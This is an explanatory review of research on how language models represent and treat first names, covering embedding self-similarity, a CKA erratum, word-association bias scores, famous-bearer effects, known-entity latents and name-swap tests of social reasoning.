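The vectors w₁ to wₙ are the contextual embeddings of one name in n sentences, all from the same layer. The formula averages the cosine over all n² − n ordered pairs of different sentences. For the three vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), the cosines are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.96, so the self-similarity is about 0.79. With 1,000 sentences, each name's score is the average over 499,500 unordered pairs.

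Wolfe and Caliskan examined the first two layers of each model, the output layer and one they call the semantic layer. They used only T5's encoder, the half of the model that reads text. In T5, the semantic and output layers have identical results throughout, so they are presumably the same layer. The correlations between training frequency and self-similarity were all strongly negative:

| Layer | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 | XLNet |
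|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.688 | −0.703 | −0.523 | −0.763 |
| Second | −0.683 | −0.681 | −0.574 | −0.732 |
| Semantic | −0.693 | −0.633 | −0.573 | −0.698 |
| Output | −0.598 | −0.640 | −0.573 | −0.649 |

A rare name's vector changes less from sentence to sentence than a common name's. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern for ordinary words in BERT, where a rare word's contextual embeddings occupy a smaller region of the embedding space.

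Wolfe and Caliskan also report averages for single-token and split names, which show how large the differences are, as a rank correlation does not. The gap ranges from slight to large. In BERT's first layer, single-token names averaged 0.901 and split names 0.923, which correspond to angles of about 26° and 23°. In GPT-2's output layer, the averages were 0.810 and 0.974, or about 36° and 13°.

They take high self-similarity to mean that the model uses less of the context when it represents the name. If so, the vectors for Nichelle in a sentence about a surgeon and in one about a defendant would differ less than the corresponding vectors for Nancy. The model could still use Nichelle's profession, because a small change in a vector can carry the relevant information, and attention can also retrieve it directly from the word "surgeon" when the model predicts what comes next.

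The study did not measure between-name similarity. It therefore leaves open whether rare names are also more like one another.

### Could the measure produce the result?

Wolfe and Caliskan did not subtract Ethayarajh's baseline for anisotropy. This makes their averages hard to compare between layers or models, but it does not affect the correlations, since the baseline is the same for every name in a layer.

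A few extreme vector entries are a more serious problem. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosines between vectors from BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet into the contributions of each of the 768 entries. In BERT's eleventh layer, one entry accounted for 88% of the average cosine between random words. When they deleted that entry, the cosines from the other 767 explained less than 5% of the variation in the original cosines. A self-similarity score from such a layer may mostly reflect how stable one entry is. The entries that dominate the cosine also influenced the models' predictions far less than their share of the cosine would suggest.

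Two features of the names study make this problem less serious. Its correlations are about as strong in the early layers, where Timkey and van Schijndel found no such dominance, as in the later ones. They also found that the extreme entries depend strongly on a word's position in the text, but the names study put every name into the same 1,000 sentences, so the positions were much the same for every name.

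Splitting is harder to rule out. Wolfe and Caliskan represented a split name by joining the vectors of its pieces end to end. If the pieces' vectors have equal magnitude, the cosine between two joined vectors is the average of the cosines between matching pieces, so pieces that score 0.95 and 0.85 give 0.90 for the name. But each piece always appears with the name's other pieces, so part of its context never changes. In GPT-2, for instance, the last piece always follows the same earlier ones. This should raise the self-similarity of any split name, regardless of how often the name occurred in training.

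Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024), in *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*, found an effect of this kind in ordinary English nouns and verbs. They averaged the vectors of a word's pieces instead of joining them. In BERT, ELECTRA and XLNet, the cosine between a word's vectors in two sentences was higher, on average, for split words than for whole words. They also trained a classifier on whole words to judge from BERT's cosine whether a word had the same meaning in both sentences. Of 97 pairs in which a split word had two different meanings, the classifier labeled only 18 as different. They advise against comparing the cosines of split words with those of whole words.

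Garí Soler and colleagues' comparison with CharacterBERT comes closest to separating the effect of splitting from that of rarity. This variant of BERT builds each word's vector from its letters and never splits a word. For the words that BERT splits, CharacterBERT's cosines between the same word's vectors in two sentences were in the normal range. The words were just as rare in English, so splitting probably caused the high cosines in BERT. However, the two models learned from partly different text. When the researchers compared different words, those that BERT splits had higher cosines in CharacterBERT too, so rarity, or something that goes with it, seems to matter for similarity between words.

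Splitting alone could explain a correlation of −0.7 between frequency and self-similarity. Frequency and splitting overlap so closely that if splitting alone determined self-similarity in BERT, the correlation could be as strong as −0.84. Wolfe and Caliskan could have tested this by computing the correlation among single-token names, but they report it only for all names together. The result is good evidence that rare names have more stable vectors in these models, but much weaker evidence that having few training examples is the reason.

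### Linear CKA and the claim of overfitting

Wolfe and Caliskan also measured how far a name's vectors move from their starting point as they pass through the layers. They used linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Linear CKA compares two sets of vectors by checking whether the same examples lie close together in both. Cosine similarity instead compares two vectors entry by entry, which makes little sense if the entries stand for different things in different networks.

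Take n examples and write their vectors from one layer into a table X, with one row per example and one column per vector entry. Do the same for another layer to get Y, and subtract each column's average from the column. Then:

linear CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

For every pair of columns, one from each table, the product YᵀX contains the sum of the products of their matching entries. The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1.

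If each table has a single column, linear CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation. For X = (−1, 0, 1) and Y = (−2, 0, 2), the products add to 4, the squares of X to 2 and the squares of Y to 8, so the score is 16/(2 × 8) = 1. For Y = (−1, 1, 0), the score is 1/(2 × 2) = 0.25. Rotating all the vectors in a layer or multiplying them by the same number does not change the score. Kornblith and colleagues showed that linear CKA can match the corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starting points, where earlier measures failed.

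Wolfe and Caliskan built a table of 1,000 rows for each name in each layer, one row per Taylor sentence, and compared it with the name's table of initial vectors. In the published results, common names tended to have higher similarity scores in every layer except GPT-2's first, where the correlation between frequency and score was −0.299. The other correlations ranged from 0.174 to 0.702, with the highest in BERT's semantic layer. In that layer, the average score was 0.149 for single-token names and 0.088 for split names.

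The overfitting claim combined this result with self-similarity. Vectors of rare names seemed to move further from their input embeddings, which Wolfe and Caliskan took to mean that the model processes these names more. Yet the vectors ended up varying less between sentences, so the extra processing apparently did not add information from the sentence. Wolfe and Caliskan inferred that it added information from the few contexts in which the name appeared during training. For example, a model that had learned a name from a few match reports might represent the person as an athlete even in a sentence about cooking.

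Even before the correction, the study inferred overfitting only indirectly. Overfitting means a model does better on its training examples than on new ones. A direct test would compare how the model handles a rare name in sentences from its training text with how it handles the same name in new sentences. The study used only the Taylor sentences.

### The erratum of November 2022

On 29 November 2022, *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* (Wolfe, 2022) reported a bug in the code for linear CKA. The code transposed the tables, swapping rows and columns, before passing them to the function. After fixing the bug, Wolfe and Caliskan could no longer show a statistically significant correlation between a name's frequency and its similarity across layers in the models they had studied.

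The erratum affects only the linear CKA results. The correlations between frequency and linear CKA no longer hold, nor do the claims that rare and split names move further from their input embeddings and undergo more processing. The name counts, the shares of single-token names, the self-similarity results and the bias scores are unchanged. The only remaining evidence for the overfitting hypothesis is high self-similarity, which would also result from splitting or from vectors that training has barely adjusted.

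Linear CKA is poorly suited to measuring how far names move, so the corrected result does not show that common and rare names move equally far. A name's input embedding is the same in all 1,000 sentences. Linear CKA subtracts the column averages, which turns the 1,000 identical rows into zeros and makes the formula 0/0. In models like GPT-2, which add a vector for each position in the text, the initial vectors can differ slightly, but only because of the name's position. A correctly calculated score therefore hardly depends on the name.

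The transposed calculation, by contrast, happened to measure something relevant. If e is the name's input embedding, all vectors have length 1 and e is the same in every sentence, the transposed formula reduces, apart from the subtraction of averages, to:

average of cos²(wᵢ, e) / √(average of cos²(wᵢ, wⱼ))

The numerator measures closeness to the input embedding, which is what Wolfe and Caliskan wanted to measure. The denominator rises with self-similarity, so rare names would score lower even if they were equally close to their input embeddings. In BERT's semantic layer, the difference in self-similarity between whole and split names would lower the score by roughly 8%, but the published averages differ by 41%. The faulty numbers may therefore reflect some real difference. Averaging the cosine between a name's contextual embeddings and its input embedding would test this directly, but the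 erratum doesn't report that calculation.

Readers who rely on the abstract of Wolfe and Caliskan will not learn of the correction. The abstract still includes the 0.702 correlation and the description of rare names as overfit, both on the publisher's page and on the preprint server arXiv, which lists only the original version from October 2021.

### The word association test

The study's measure of bias comes from Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They adapted a psychological test in which people sort words faster when the paired ideas seem to them to belong together. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses cosine similarity in place of reaction time. For a word w and two lists of attribute words, such as pleasant words A and unpleasant words B, the association is:

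s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

To compare two groups of names, the test takes the difference between the groups' average associations and divides it by the standard deviation of the association over all the names. It then randomly reassigns the names to the two groups many times and counts how often the difference is at least as large.

In GloVe, a set of embeddings with one fixed vector per word, European American names were more strongly associated with pleasant words than African American names were. The difference was 1.41 standard deviations; psychologists consider 0.8 large. For the names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, it was 1.50 with lists of 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words, and 1.28 with newer lists of eight each. Women's names were more strongly associated with family, relative to career, than men's names were. Caliskan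 and colleagues had to drop some African American names because they were too rare in the corpus, and they removed an equal number of European American names at random.

A variant of the test measures a single word's association and divides it by the standard deviation of the word's cosines with all the attribute words. Suppose a name has cosines of 0.3 and 0.2 with two pleasant words, and 0.2 and 0.1 with two unpleasant ones. The averages are 0.25 and 0.15, so the association is 0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation of the four cosines, about 0.07, gives a score of about 1.4. This variant suits contextual models because the subtraction removes anything that raises all the cosines equally, and the division compensates for a narrower spread of cosines.

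### Bias scores and frequency

Wolfe and Caliskan computed such scores for each name and correlated them with training frequency. For race they used only the names of minority groups, and for gender only women's names:

| Association | Names | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant over unpleasant, 25 words each | Minority | 0.492 | −0.011 | 0.020 | −0.139 |
| Pleasant over unpleasant, 8 words each | Minority | −0.021 | −0.022 | 0.229 | 0.020 |
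| Career over family | Women's | −0.553 | 0.065 | 0.063 | −0.333 |
| Maths over arts | Women's | −0.311 | 0.139 | 0.094 | −0.199 |
| Science over arts | Women's | −0.304 | 0.244 | −0.080 | 0.164 |

A positive number in the first two rows means that more frequent minority names have more pleasant associations. The abstract highlights the 0.492 for BERT, but that correlation disappears with the shorter word lists. T5 shows a modest correlation with the short lists and none with the long ones. Of the eight results for race, five are practically zero and one is negative. If language models generally associated rare minority names with unpleasantness, the results should not depend so heavily on which pleasant and unpleasant words the researchers choose.

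The figure of 0.492 is also limited evidence about race. Of the 920 minority names, 432 are Hispanic, 419 are Asian and only 69 are Black. Pooling the groups can create a correlation that exists in none of them. If Asian names were both more frequent and more closely associated with pleasantness in BERT than Hispanic names, the pooled correlation would be positive even if frequency made no difference within either group. The table also doesn't give the correlation for White names. If it were equally strong among them, the finding would be about rare names in general, and would affect minorities more only because more of their names are rare.

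### When frequency distorts the bias score

The association between rarity and unpleasantness may come partly from the test itself. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) analysed 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. They trained a word2vec model on tweets from all the areas, continued its training separately on 500,000 tweets from each area, and calculated a WEAT score for anti-Black bias in each area's model. The scores had a correlation of 0.23 with both the area's average result on the psychological test of implicit racial bias and its level of openly stated bias.

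But three other correlations had the wrong sign. Areas with more racial resentment, more opposition to affirmative action or more residential segregation had lower scores for anti-Black bias. Once van Loon and colleagues controlled for how often Black names occurred in an area's tweets relative to White ones, none of the five relationships remained statistically significant. They concluded that the test had mainly measured how rare Black names were, which depended on how many Black people lived in the area.

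Their explanation is that people use positive words more often than negative ones, and that embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency near each other. A rare name then ends up closer to unpleasant words, even if no one wrote anything unpleasant about its bearers. The same mechanism could explain the 0.492 in BERT. It might also explain why the two pairs of word lists disagree, if the pleasant words are much more frequent than the unpleasant ones in one pair but not in the other. Comparing the frequencies of the words in each list would be a simple check.

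Experiments with shuffled text confirm that frequency alone can change such scores. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (*Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, 2022) shuffled all the words of Wikipedia, which destroys every real association, and trained three kinds of static embeddings on the result. The cosines still depended on the words' frequencies. In a separate experiment with the original text, they deleted sentences containing "he" until the word occurred about 10,000 times instead of nearly 12 million. In GloVe, "war" and "battle" then scored as more female than "hostess". Valentini and Fernandez Slezak (*The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, 2023) found that frequent words tended to score as male in GloVe and in word2vec's skip-gram model, even in shuffled text. A measure based directly on how often words occur together had no clear dependence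 on frequency.

All of these experiments used static embeddings, which have one fixed vector per word, and the distortion may differ in contextual models. Frequent words look more alike than they are in the static embeddings, but Zhou and colleagues found that they look less alike in BERT. The experiments show that differences in name frequency can distort an association score, but they can't be used to work out how much of BERT's 0.492 is an artefact.

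Testing which names models choose avoids the problem because it needs no cosines. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) had current models choose between two names in various sentences. The models generally favoured more popular names and names with stronger White associations, while the number of tokens in a name had no apparent effect. Popularity and race had weak effects compared with the order of the names. Depending on the model, the name listed first was between 2.5 and 22 times as likely to be chosen. Gender and age also mattered more than popularity and race, with the models favouring women's names and older names. These results suggest that a preference for common names persists in newer models, but they don't show that it comes from the vector properties that Wolfe and Caliskan measured.

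### More exposure, stronger stereotypes

In BERT, the pattern for women's names was the opposite of the one for race. The more frequent a woman's name was, the more BERT associated it with family over career (a correlation of −0.553) and with the arts over maths and science (about −0.3 for each). XLNet showed a weaker form of this pattern for career and maths, but not for science. In GPT-2 all three correlations were slightly positive, so more frequent names were, if anything, less stereotyped.

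Wolfe and Caliskan suggest that each encounter with a woman's name reinforces its link with female stereotypes. This would fit the finding by Merullo and colleagues that two things must appear together many times in a model's training data before the model represents their relation reliably. A rare name may escape a stereotype because the model has barely learned that it is a woman's name. The naming data allow a related explanation. If rare names in the female group are more often ones that men also have, their weaker stereotypes would reflect ambiguity about gender rather than a lack of exposure. The frequency of the words for career and family could also distort these scores, as it could distort the scores for race.

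Wolfe and Caliskan recommend including more text about minority groups in training corpora, which would make these groups' names more frequent and probably reduce the differences in tokenization and self-similarity. They add that the names also need to appear in fair and diverse contexts. If BERT's results for women's names reflect learning from text, adding sentences in which women look after children and men run companies would improve the training of the vectors for women's names but also strengthen the stereotypes associated with them.

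## Names the model recognises: famous bearers and signals for known and unknown people

Models can also distort common names. If most sentences about a Donald in a model's training text concern Donald Trump, the model may attach some of Trump's associations to other people named Donald. *You are grounded!* (Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord, 2020) looked for this effect in models from 2018 and 2019, including RoBERTa, XLNet and four sizes of GPT-2.

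### From first name to famous surname

Shwartz and colleagues tested whether the model's most likely continuation of a famous person's first name was that person's surname. They used the first names of people prominent in American news in 2018 and of major historical figures, and put each name at the end of four prompts. One prompt was just the name. The others placed it in a CNN report, the announcement of a biography, or an introduction of the writer's best friend.

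For people in the news, GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, produced the surname 62% of the time after the CNN prompt, 51% after the name alone and 21% after the best-friend prompt. The training text made a large difference. The original GPT, trained on fiction, averaged 5% across the four prompts. Transformer-XL, trained on Wikipedia, averaged 15% for people in the news and 42% for historical figures.

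The table gives GPT-2 XL's likeliest next word for five names, with its probability. The ranks compare names of the same gender.

| First name | Rank in the 1990 census | Famous bearer's mentions in the news | Name alone | CNN report | Biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald | 15 | 2,844,894 | Trump, 70.8% | Trump, 99.0% | Trump, 93.2% |
| Hillary | 788 | 373,952 | Clinton, 80.9% | Clinton, 91.6% | Clinton, 82.9% |
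| Robert | 3 | 322,466 | B. (Reich), 2.1% | Mueller, 82.2% | F. (Kennedy), 13.5% |
| Elizabeth | 5 | 58,370 | a comma, 4.7% | Warren, 90.1% | Taylor, 17.1% |
| Marco | 363 | 56,224 | Rubio, 15.2% | Rubio, 98.1% | Polo, 68.4% |

How strongly a first name is associated with one person seems to depend on that person's share of the name's mentions. Robert Mueller appeared in the news almost as often as Hillary Clinton, yet "Hillary" alone points to Clinton, while "Robert" hardly points to anyone. There are many more other Roberts to write about than other Hillarys. Donald is a common name, but Trump's share of its mentions was enormous. Two names with the same training frequency can therefore have very different associations.

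Context can override a small share. After the CNN prompt, GPT-2 XL gave Mueller 82%. But it still gave Trump 34% when the prompt introduced Donald as a best friend.

### What GPT-2 writes about a Donald

Shwartz and colleagues next had each model write 50 continuations of "[name] is a" for Donald and about 200 other names. They removed the names and trained classifiers to tell which of two names a text had come from. They scored the classifiers with F1, an accuracy measure that reaches 1 when there are no errors. For GPT-2 XL, the average score across names was 0.55, compared with 0.97 for Bernie and 0.92 for Donald. Virginia and Irma also scored above 0.7, probably because Virginia is a state and Irma was a much-reported hurricane.

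A sentiment classifier then rated how negative the texts were. In GPT-2 medium, Donald averaged 0.629, compared with 0.350 for all names, a difference of 3.5 standard deviations. The rankings are noisy because each name had only 50 texts. In GPT-2 XL, for example, the most negative name was Alice. But the researchers repeated the test with two other text lengths and another sampling method, for a total of 16 runs across the four GPT-2 models. Hillary was among the ten most negative names in all 16 runs, and Donald was in 14.

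The repeated runs also included names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment. In Transformer-XL, Lakisha had the most negative texts of any name at both alternative lengths. With the longer texts, the name scored 0.325, six standard deviations above the average of 0.102. Shwartz and colleagues do not discuss this result. Their list contains no famous Lakisha, so a famous bearer probably does not explain it. The name's rarity, its tokens and its association with Black women could still be explanations.

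### Name swaps that change the answer

For the last test, on reading comprehension, Shwartz and colleagues wrote 26 short templates, each with two people and a question about them. In one, the first person is good with technology, the second avoids it, and the model has to decide who is likelier to run a personal email server. The answer should depend only on each person's description. The researchers counted a flip if the model chose the technology enthusiast with the names in one order but chose the person who avoids technology when they swapped the names.

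The tested models were further trained on either SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, or Winogrande, a set of sentences that each have a blank and two options for filling it. Some were also trained on RACE, a dataset of exam questions that is unrelated to race.

| Model | Further training | Flips overall | Names that flipped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | SQuAD | 15.7% | Meghan 36.8%, Hillary 26.9%, Mark 25.6%, Andrew 25.3%, Michelle 24.0% |
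| RoBERTa-large | SQuAD | 9.8% | Hillary 34.6%, Emily 19.6%, Meghan 18.4%, Christopher 18.2%, Barack 17.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | RACE, SQuAD | 7.7% | Hillary 17.1%, Meghan 16.3%, Lindsey 15.2%, Mary 15.0%, Donald 14.2% |
| XLNet-base | SQuAD | 7.3% | Dianne 20.7%, Donald 16.5%, Meghan 16.4%, Irma 15.9%, Mary 15.5% |
| XLNet-large | SQuAD | 14.8% | Emily 23.2%, Irma 21.9%, Thomas 21.5%, Jennifer 19.2%, Christine 19.0% |
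| RoBERTa-large | Winogrande | 2.5% | Chuck 7.5%, Hillary 5.4%, Dianne 5.4%, Kimberly 4.7%, Timothy 4.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | RACE, Winogrande | 0.2% | Hillary 2.4%, Barack 2.2%, Barbara 1.1%, Margaret 0.6%, Meghan 0.6% |

Hillary is in the top five for every RoBERTa model. But famous bearers can't be the whole explanation, because XLNet-large flipped often and its top five includes no politician. A low flip rate isn't always a good sign. XLNet-base flipped on only 7.3% of swaps but answered just 54.5% of the questions correctly, so it often gave the same wrong answer in both orders.

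Training on Winogrande nearly removed the effect. Shwartz and colleagues suggest that the dataset's many examples with arbitrary names taught the model to ignore who the names might belong to. These flip rates are a poor guide to how current models behave, because current models receive far more training after the initial text prediction. Which people are famous will also have changed. The more detailed evidence from later models concerns full names, and whether the model has learned anything about the person or thing they refer to.

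### Sparse autoencoders

To find signals of this kind, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder. This is a small separate network that rewrites one of the model's vectors as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here x is the model's vector, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and b is a fixed offset. Each a, called an activation, indicates how strongly its direction is present. Researchers call each dictionary entry a latent and say that it fires when its activation is above zero. In the type used for Gemma, activations below a learned threshold become zero.

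Training minimises a loss: the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty, λ, for each latent that fires. Suppose x is (3, 4.1), the offset is zero, and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions together reproduce x exactly, with a loss of 2λ. The third alone, with an activation of 5, gives (3, 4), with a loss of 0.01 + λ. If λ is 0.1, the losses are 0.2 and 0.11, so the single direction is better. The penalty makes training favour directions that summarise a recurring pattern, and researchers can often identify the pattern by reading the texts on which the latent fires.

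### Latents for known and unknown entities

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to study how Google's Gemma 2 models distinguish names they can recall facts about from names they can't. They collected about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, an online database, and had the models complete statements such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the cases in between.

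They then looked at the vector at the last token of each name, where the early layers have combined the name's pieces. For each latent, they computed a separation score:

separation = share of known entities on which it fires − share of unknown entities on which it fires

A latent that fires on 80% of known entities and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.7. For latents that detect unknown entities, they reversed the subtraction. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which has 26 layers, the best scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. For the later experiments, they chose the two latents that worked best across all four kinds of entity.

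The known-entity latent fires on "Michael Jordan", and the unknown-entity latent fires on the misspelled "Michael Joordan". Ferrando and colleagues also tested the latents on the titles of 283 songs released after the training data ended, which were unlikely to appear in that data. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the unknown-entity latent fired on 53% of the titles and the known-entity latent on 6%.

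The latents might merely detect predictable tokens, since "Jordan" is easier to guess after "Michael" than "Joordan" is. Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation between the latents' activations and the probability the model gave each token in ordinary web text. This is a weak test, because the latents rarely fire. If a latent fires on 0.5% of tokens, and those tokens are one standard deviation less predictable than the rest, the correlation is only about 0.07. They measured 0.067 for the known-entity latent. They did not compare the latents' activations with training frequency.

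### Strengthening the signals

Ferrando and colleagues next steered the chat version of the model on 100 questions about unknown entities, adding a latent's direction to the vectors at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's turn. Adding the unknown-entity latent made the model decline nearly all the questions, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. The known-entity latent reduced refusals slightly, and in one example it made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. When they altered the model's weights so that no component could write to the unknown-entity direction, refusals dropped sharply.

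They traced part of the mechanism to attention. In later layers, certain attention heads (the separate units in an attention block) fetch facts from the last token of the name. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one head promoted "NBA" and "Clippers". These heads attended less to unknown names than to known ones. Strengthening the unknown-entity latent reduced this attention even for known names, and strengthening the known-entity latent increased it.

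The results were weaker in other models. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the top unknown-entity latent lowered attention significantly more than a random latent in only one of ten comparisons, but the second-best did so in nine. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the unknown-entity latent increased refusals, but the known-entity latent did not reduce them.

### Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin in Claude

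Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a group of features (Anthropic's word for latents) makes Claude respond that it lacks the information to answer. A question about Michael Jordan activates features for known entities, which suppress this default, so Claude answers. A question about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, does not activate them, so Claude declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude claimed that Batkin plays chess.

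The same error can occur without intervention when Claude recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person. The known-entity features may still suppress the default refusal, and Claude then makes something up. Recognising a name is therefore partly separate from knowing facts about its bearer. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

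### Does the model normally use these signals?

Later work supports the finding that models separate known from unknown entities. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, found a similar latent in the middle layers of Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model. Given one known and one unknown entity, the latent ranked them correctly about 81% of the time. A linear probe reached 89%, but the difference was within the margin of error. It is less clear whether models rely on such signals when they answer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that four models separated real from invented entities perfectly along one direction, from as early as layer 5, but that steering along that direction barely changed the models' behaviour.

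Che and Li (2026) ran the most thorough re-test in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*. They repeated the steering on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with 400 questions about unknown entities, and the share of questions the model declined rose from 33% to 79%. The original result was nearly 100%, and part of the gap comes from scoring. Ferrando and colleagues had identified refusals by searching the answers for typical refusal phrases, and by that rule the new refusal rate was 92%.

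Steering this strongly adds a vector about twice as long as the original. If the two are perpendicular, their sum has a cosine of 0.89 with the added direction, so little of the original direction remains. Che and Li therefore tested the latent at values it takes on ordinary text. On 400 new questions, its activation never exceeded 31.7. Setting it to 15.5, a high but normal value, raised the share of declined questions by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Setting it to 117.8, the level that the original steering reached, raised the share by 12 points. This edit may have had a smaller effect than the full steering because it changed only one token.

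Another of their experiments compared common and rare names for the same thing, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation, BFP4F. Across 500 pairs, Gemma answered factual questions correctly 11.2 percentage points more often when given the common name. Copying the whole vector from the last token of the common name into the prompt with the rare name recovered 10.6 of those points. Copying only the value of the known-entity latent lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. Nearly all of the common name's advantage therefore comes from information in the vector other than this latent's value.

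A broader signal may do better. Che and Li also tested a direction computed as the difference between the average vectors of known and unknown entities. In Llama, giving known entities the values of unknown ones along this direction reproduced 89% of the natural difference in how often the model declined to answer. The reverse edit removed only 7%, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma, the figures were 27% and 61%. The signal can therefore affect behaviour at normal strength, but the size of the effect depends on the model and on whether known or unknown entities are edited.

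### From full names to first names

None of these experiments tested whether an unfamiliar first name activates the unknown-entity signal and makes a model treat a job applicant worse. They used full names, titles and places, and prompted models for facts they either had or hadn't learned. A résumé supplies the relevant facts, so a model screening applicants doesn't need to recall any about them.

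A familiar first name also doesn't make a person known. The models treated Michael Batkin and Wilson Brown as unknown, although Michael and Wilson are ordinary first names. Nearly all job applicants are unknown to a language model, whether their name is Emily or Lakisha. A rare first name would therefore matter here only if it strengthened the signal for unknown people beyond the level that any stranger's name produces. The response to "Michael Joordan" means this might be possible for unusual spellings such as Emilee, but that misspelling also breaks the link to a famous person.

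Even if rare first names did strengthen the unknown-entity signal, this could increase or decrease bias. The model might describe the applicant less confidently and give a lower score. But Ferrando and colleagues found that the signal reduced attention to the name. If it does the same in a résumé, less information would flow from the name to the decision, and the name's racial and gender associations might matter less.

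Researchers could adapt Che and Li's test of common and rare names. They would need a model with public training text, such as OLMo, to count how often each name occurs. They would pair common and rare first names that have the same number of tokens and similar length, race and gender associations, leaving out names with a dominant famous bearer. Both names in a pair would appear with the same surname and résumé. The researchers could derive the known–unknown direction from a separate set of people. They would measure it at the end of both the first name and the surname, since the vector at the first name cannot yet reflect the surname.

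If the model scored the common names higher, the researchers would copy the common name's value along this direction into the résumé with the rare name, and calculate:

share reproduced = (edited rare-name score − original rare-name score) / (common-name score − original rare-name score)

If the common name scores 7.2 and the rare one 6.8, an edit to the familiarity signal that raises the rare name's score to 6.9 closes 0.1 of the 0.4 gap, or 25%. Researchers would also make the reverse edit, since the two can give different results, and copy the whole vector from one name to the other. If copying the whole vector closed the gap but editing the familiarity signal did not, something else in the name's representation would be responsible. Running the test separately for Black and White names would show whether familiarity contributes equally to both groups' scores.

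The sample would have to be large. With 500 pairs, Che and Li's estimate of the accuracy gap had a margin of error of 3.6 percentage points. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, reducing it to 0.9 points would take about 8,000 pairs. If names change the share of applicants that a model recommends by only a point or two, a study of a few hundred names could easily miss the effect.

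## The 200 most and 200 least common names in a test of social reasoning

Wolfe and Caliskan measured the vectors of first names, while Shwartz and colleagues measured what models wrote and answered about people with those names. Jeoung, Diesner and Kilicoglu (2023) did both in *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models*. They found that three models answered slightly less consistently when a person had a very rare name. They also found a gap between the vectors of common and rare names in one of the models, and they think this gap partly explains the inconsistency.

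### The questions and the names

The questions come from Social IQa, a 2019 dataset of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. In one, a person goes for a routine checkup every four months and hears that they need rest. The model has to choose whether the person will next want to call the doctor, finish all their projects and put off resting, or take time off from work. The correct answer is to take time off, whoever the person is. Jeoung and colleagues replaced the name and pronouns in each question with blanks, then filled them with one name after another and the matching pronouns.

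The researchers took the names from Social Security records of American births over 139 years. One list has the 200 names with the most births, including Mary, Elizabeth, James and Robert, and the other has the 200 with the fewest, including Andrine and Windfield. The lists rank names by how many people were given them, not by how often they appear in training data. The researchers also compared men's names with women's, and counted unisex names such as Lee in both groups.

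The researchers tested GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, each with an added linear layer that turns the model's vectors into a choice of answer. They tested each model before and after fine-tuning, which consisted of ten passes of further training on Social IQa's questions.

### Two routes from name to answer

Jeoung and colleagues draw a causal graph with two routes. On the direct route, the model responds to the name itself. On the indirect route, the name determines whether the text contains "he" or "she", and the model responds to the pronoun. To estimate the direct effect, they keep the questions fixed and compare two lists of names:

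direct effect = sum over questions of (average result for one list − average result for the other)

To measure the indirect effect, they keep the question and the name fixed and change only the pronouns, so Pat is "he" in one version and "she" in the other.

The experimenters decide which name goes into which question, so a difference in results between the lists must come from the names. Rarity may not be the cause, because the lists may also differ in token count and in their associations with race, age or things other than people. The graph has no separate arrows for these properties. An and Rudinger controlled for several of them in experiments on the same kind of question.

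The comparison of men's and women's names also mixes direct and indirect effects, because replacing James with Mary changes the pronouns as well as the name. Comparing common and rare names of the same gender avoids this problem.

The wording of the questions may also have differed between the two lists. In the paper's printed examples, a question about someone who likes parties has an answer option that mentions a "party boy" when the person is James or Robert, but a "party girl" when the person is Navajo or Windfield, although the pronoun is "he" in all four cases. If the test questions had the same error, some questions with rare men's names contained a contradiction that was absent from those with common men's names.

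### Correct answers and consistent answers

The study has two measures. The one called accuracy compares how often the model is wrong with each list. The other, agreement, ignores which answer is correct and measures how often different names lead to the same answer. For N names and three possible answers, it is:

agreement = [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + n₃(n₃ − 1)] / [N(N − 1)]

Here n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the numbers of names for which the model picks each answer. If the model picks "take time off" for eight of ten names and "call the doctor" for the other two, the agreement is (8 × 7 + 2 × 1)/(10 × 9) = 58/90, or about 0.64. This is the probability that two names drawn at random from the ten get the same answer. Jeoung and colleagues describe the score as running from 0 to 1, but with 200 names and only three answers it can't fall below 0.33.

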